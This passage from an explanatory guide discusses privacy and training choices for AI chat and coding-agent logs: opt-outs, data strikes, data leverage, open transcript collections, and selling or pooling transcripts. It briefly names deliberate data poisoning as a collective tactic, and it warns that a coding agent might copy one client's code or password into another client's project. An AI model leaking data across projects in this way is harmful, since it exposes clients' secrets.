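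Ruth should also replace the family's names before she uploads anything and check the result by hand, since the children's names are the most important to catch. She could use a local model on an encrypted office computer to draft a summary of the report on the children, and then read the report herself. If the model is too weak to be useful, she should not use AI for that document.

Priya writes booking software for dental practices and uses a coding agent on a personal plan. She should first check her contracts, because a client may forbid her to send its code to an AI company. If it does, she can ask to use the client's own business account or run a local model. If it doesn't, she should turn off both Codex settings, or Claude's single one, and run the agent in a separate container for each client's project. Otherwise, an agent looking for an example might copy one practice's code or password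 into another's project. She should also fill the practice database with invented patients. A temporary chat won't help with this work.

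## Sharing logs on purpose, alone or as a group

Priya's clients have a say over the code in her transcripts, but much of what people type into an assistant concerns only themselves and would do little harm if it leaked. People can keep that material private, let the provider train on it, or share it on their own terms.

### Why someone might leave training on

When Anthropic asked its users in 2025 for permission to train on their chats, it promised better models and safety filters "less likely to flag harmless conversations". A nurse whose questions about fatal doses keep triggering a filter has good reason to want that. GitHub expects real-world data to make Copilot's suggestions more accurate and secure, and to help it catch bugs before they reach customers. It saw gains from Microsoft employees' data and wants to extend them to more kinds of work. That is plausible, since Microsoft engineers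 probably write little code for small retailers, for example.

Sharing logs probably helps people similar to the sharer most. In *Data Strikes* (2019), Vincent, Hecht and Sen simulated a film recommendation service and removed the ratings of half its female users. Recommendations for the remaining women got worse by 0.38%, about four times the loss for everyone else. If people in cautious professions opt out more than others, assistants may suit them less well.

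One person's decision to share or withhold their logs barely affects the model. Supporters of sharing also point to the small effect of refusing, but this is no reason to prefer either choice.

### What no filter removes

A privacy filter can delete Mr Okafor's password from a log, but the log will still show that he noticed the agent had changed the wrong file. In *The Coding Agent Data Deal*, Vincent argues that transcripts make it easier to train agents that copy users' habits, decisions and ways of solving problems. He suspects that for the typical user, helping to train their own replacement may be a greater threat than a leak. He adds that some people may withhold data to avoid contributing to a capability that worries them.

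Vincent counts the cheap subscription as users' only compensation, but Anthropic and OpenAI subscribers who refuse to let the companies train on their chats pay the same price. Meta's coding agent, released on 5 August 2026, does cost much less for customers who let the company train on their work, according to Axios' *Verb lets you sell your data to AI labs for training* (2026).

Companies that hold other people's records do get paid for them. Keelan Miskell, who closed his crypto start-up in 2026, received about $25,000 for its code and expected about $15,000 more for its files and messages, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). In August Google outbid a rival for the records of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines, offering $10 million for data that included 100 million emails and 500 million Teams messages, or less than two cents a message.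 The flight attendants' union objected on privacy grounds.

In a study of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that success depended on how well people understood their problem, not on whether they had trained as programmers. It concluded that agents reward expertise and do not replace it. But Anthropic sells Claude Code, and the division of work between people and agents is changing quickly. In *SWE-chat*, the share of sessions in which agents wrote at least 99% of the saved code rose from 18.3% in February 2026 to 52.6% in early September, though the collection also added many new projects over that time. Users also reveal their expertise in the transcript when they correct an agent, so a later model may learn some of it.

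Still, refusing does little to protect one person's job, unless that person's methods are ones few others could supply. The provider can learn common methods from people who accept, and a programmer who opted out will face the same new model as colleagues who didn't. For most people, then, the fear of replacement is a reason to refuse as a group.

### Data as labour

Vincent sees "data labor" in coding sessions, but the idea is older and also covers ratings and clicks. On this view, users are unpaid workers who could form unions and bargain with companies. Others treat data as capital, which people can withhold from a company as they would their money.

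Vincent has worked on the labour version since before coding agents existed. He uses "data strike" to mean a group refusing to supply data or deleting data it has already supplied. Unlike boycotters, strikers can keep using the service, so someone who can't give up an assistant can still switch training off.

*Data Leverage* (2020) describes options besides striking. People can give their data to a competitor or deliberately supply misleading data, which researchers call poisoning. They can also delete old data, but the effect depends on whether regulators can make the company retrain.

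### How much a model loses when users withdraw

Vincent and colleagues trained their recommender on public collections of film ratings, then measured what share of the films people had rated four stars or more came near the top of their lists. With everyone's data, the share was 77.4%. A strike by 30% of users lowered it to 76.7%. That drop of 0.7 points was half of what personalisation had added, because ranking films by their average rating, with no personalisation, scored only 1.4 points below the full system.

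| Model | Who or what withdrew | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Film recommender, 1 million ratings | 30% of users | Lost 50.2% of the benefit of personalisation |
| Film recommender, 20 million ratings | 30% of users | Lost 37.0% of that benefit |
| Image classifier, 25,000 images | 36% of images, at random | Accuracy fell from about 88% to 83.2% |
| Same classifier | 36%, chosen together in advance | Accuracy fell to 81.6% |
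| Same classifier | 36%, chosen again after each batch | Accuracy fell to 62.7% |
| Language models with 1.5 billion weights | Websites that had opted out by January 2025 | Almost no loss in general knowledge, some in biomedicine |

The classifier results come from *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026). Its coordinated strikers ranked every image by how much it added, on average, to the accuracy of models trained on the others, and deleted the most valuable first. Ranking the images only once did little better than chance. Ranking them again after every 1,000 deletions lowered accuracy far more, because each new ranking reflected what the weakened model now depended on. Real users couldn't do this, since they would need to see the whole training set and have the company update the model after each batch. When the model was updated with an approximate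 unlearning method instead of retraining, even well-chosen deletions hardly lowered accuracy.

The last row comes from *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), which tested the effect of obeying websites' opt-outs. Its experiment is the closest of these to a chat assistant, though it concerns published text. The loss in biomedicine came from leaving out major publishers, so a strike by specialists may matter more than a much larger strike by the general public.

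None of these simulations used chat logs, and I expect a strike against an assistant to have less effect than the film results suggest.

Strikers accounted for roughly 30 of the 37 points lost in the larger film simulation, because they lost all personalisation. People who kept sharing lost only 4.2%, compared with 25.4% in the smaller simulation, because a large dataset contains many users with similar tastes. An assistant answers equally well with training switched off, so if some of its users withheld their logs, only the smaller loss to people who kept sharing would remain.

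Few strikes would reach 30% of users anyway. At Netflix, that would have meant about 55 million subscribers, according to Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike*. In the small survey cited earlier, only 7% of assistant users had opted out.

Giving data to a competitor looks more effective. Vincent and Hecht (2021), in *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage*, simulated a large company with everyone's data and a small one that received copies from some users. They measured how far the small company caught up:

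share of the gap closed = (small − baseline) ÷ (large − baseline)

Suppose a model with almost no data is right 50% of the time, the large company's model 100% and the small company's 70%. The small company has then closed 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 40%, of the gap. On four tasks, including image recognition and the detection of abusive comments, data from 5% of users closed about half of the gap, and data from 20% closed at least 80%. Deleting the same data from the large company added little, closing at most another five percentage points of the gap even when 30% of users did it.

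Because each additional log adds less, a newcomer gains a lot from logs that a large company would hardly miss. But these models were cheap to train, and a small company that received millions of transcripts would still need the money and chips to build a leading assistant.

### Open collections of chats and transcripts

People who want to help smaller developers and researchers can publish their logs, though large companies can then use them too. Publishing is also harder to undo than leaving a training switch on, because other people may have downloaded copies.

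WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations used in several of the studies described earlier, is the best-known example of people sharing ordinary chats. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), the Allen Institute for AI ran two free chatbots and asked users to consent twice before they could start. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used WildChat's larger successor and kept about 2.5 million conversations after filtering, but excluded everything from September 2024 onwards because of strange spikes in activity.

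The earlier tests showed that the automatic clean-up missed many personal details, though WildChat's creators redact more on request. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) also linked chats that seemed to come from one person using several IP addresses, so users can be less anonymous than they expect. People mentioned in the chats never consented. The argument for accepting these risks is that without such collections, only companies could study how people use assistants.

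Coding transcripts have several homes:

- **SWE-chat**, run at Stanford University, held about 18,000 sessions from 707 public projects in September 2026. The code was already public, but an agent may have read other files during a session.
- **ACT-2.5B** contains 26,999 sessions from developers who agreed to publication, according to *ACT 2.5B*. Its creators are anonymous while their paper is under review, and have released only 183 sessions. They drew 200 for this preview and withheld 17 after screening, mostly because of embedded images. At that rate, about 2,300 sessions in the full set would need to stay out.
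- **Trace Commons** accepts sessions only from public, openly licensed projects, never from private or client code. Trace Commons' *An open commons for code agent traces* describes software that removes names and secrets on the donor's computer, after which a volunteer or other maintainer reviews the donation. The project seems to be at an early stage, and its size is unclear.
- **DataClaw** publishes a person's own Claude Code and Codex history on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. Its developer, peteromallet, in *DataClaw*, calls it a performance art project and warns that its redaction is "NOT foolproof" and can miss other people's personal data. Each user publishes a separate dataset, so there is no single collection to measure.

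Hugging Face also accepts session files directly from a user's disk, with "no preprocessing needed" (*Agent Traces on the Hub*, 2026). This is convenient but risky, because the files may contain everything the agent read. Users should redact the files and then read them through before uploading.

### Selling transcripts and buying access together

Developers can also sell their sessions. Arca pays in USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, for Claude sessions from private code projects. Arca's *earn from the coding you already do* promises to delete an upload if the developer turns down the offer, but lists no owner, typical price or number of users. Private projects often belong to an employer or contain a client's data, and developers have no right to sell sessions from those projects. Sellers may also want to check whether their assistant's terms let a buyer train on its replies.

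Verb, a marketplace launched in August 2026, lets people set a price for records of their phone use, such as shopping and social media. It excludes passwords, text messages and health data. According to Axios, earlier attempts to pay consumers for data have struggled. Vana, a start-up that came out of MIT, asks users to pool their data and vote on which companies may train on it, but other people who appear in the data have no vote.

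In *The Coding Agent Data Deal*, Vincent suggests that users of coding agents could pool the transcripts saved on their own computers, clean and label them, and sell them to AI companies. They could also form a consumer cooperative that buys API access, which would put individuals under commercial terms. The cooperative could make the transcripts easier to sell, because a company has less reason to buy transcripts it already holds. It is only a proposal so far.

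The cooperative's main difficulty is price. In the earlier example, Mr Okafor's month of coding cost $20 on Claude Pro and $200 through the API. For him to break even, the cooperative would have to earn him $180 a month from his transcripts or negotiate a very large discount. Members might also have to trust the cooperative with their logs, because their prompts could pass through an account it holds.

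Larger groups may also face legal trouble. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) warns that competition law might treat joint bargaining over data as anticompetitive, and that fear of this may stop people organising. Its proposals include joint ventures that pool data and negotiate licences. Sellers would also need a reasonable estimate of what their data is worth, which is hard to make while AI companies publish no comparison of models trained with and without it.

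### Deciding by content and account

On a personal account, the training switch covers nearly everything, so people should set it according to the most sensitive material they regularly enter. With it off, they can still share individual logs.

| Content | Training switch on a personal account | Publishing or selling a single log |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions that a stranger could read | On or off, as you prefer | Fine after a check for names |
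| Health, money, or details about other people | Off | No |
| Code in a public project | On only if the agent can reach nothing else | Fine after redaction and a read-through |
| Private code that you own | Off | Only if you would accept the code becoming public |
| An employer's or client's material | Off | Only with the owner's written permission |
| Methods or ideas you live by | Off | Only for a price you would accept for the method itself |

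On a business account or the API, training is normally off, and it should stay off unless whoever owns the data decides otherwise. An employee can't make that decision for the firm, and even a sole trader who pays for the API needs his customers' permission before sharing their records.

Ms Keller should keep training off because her history includes a lease with her landlord's details. She can still help improve ChatGPT by rating a reply in a harmless chat about a recipe. Mr Okafor should keep it off too, because his shop's project contains customers' addresses. If he also writes a free gear-ratio calculator in a separate public project, he can run the agent in a container that holds only that project and donate those sessions to Trace Commons.
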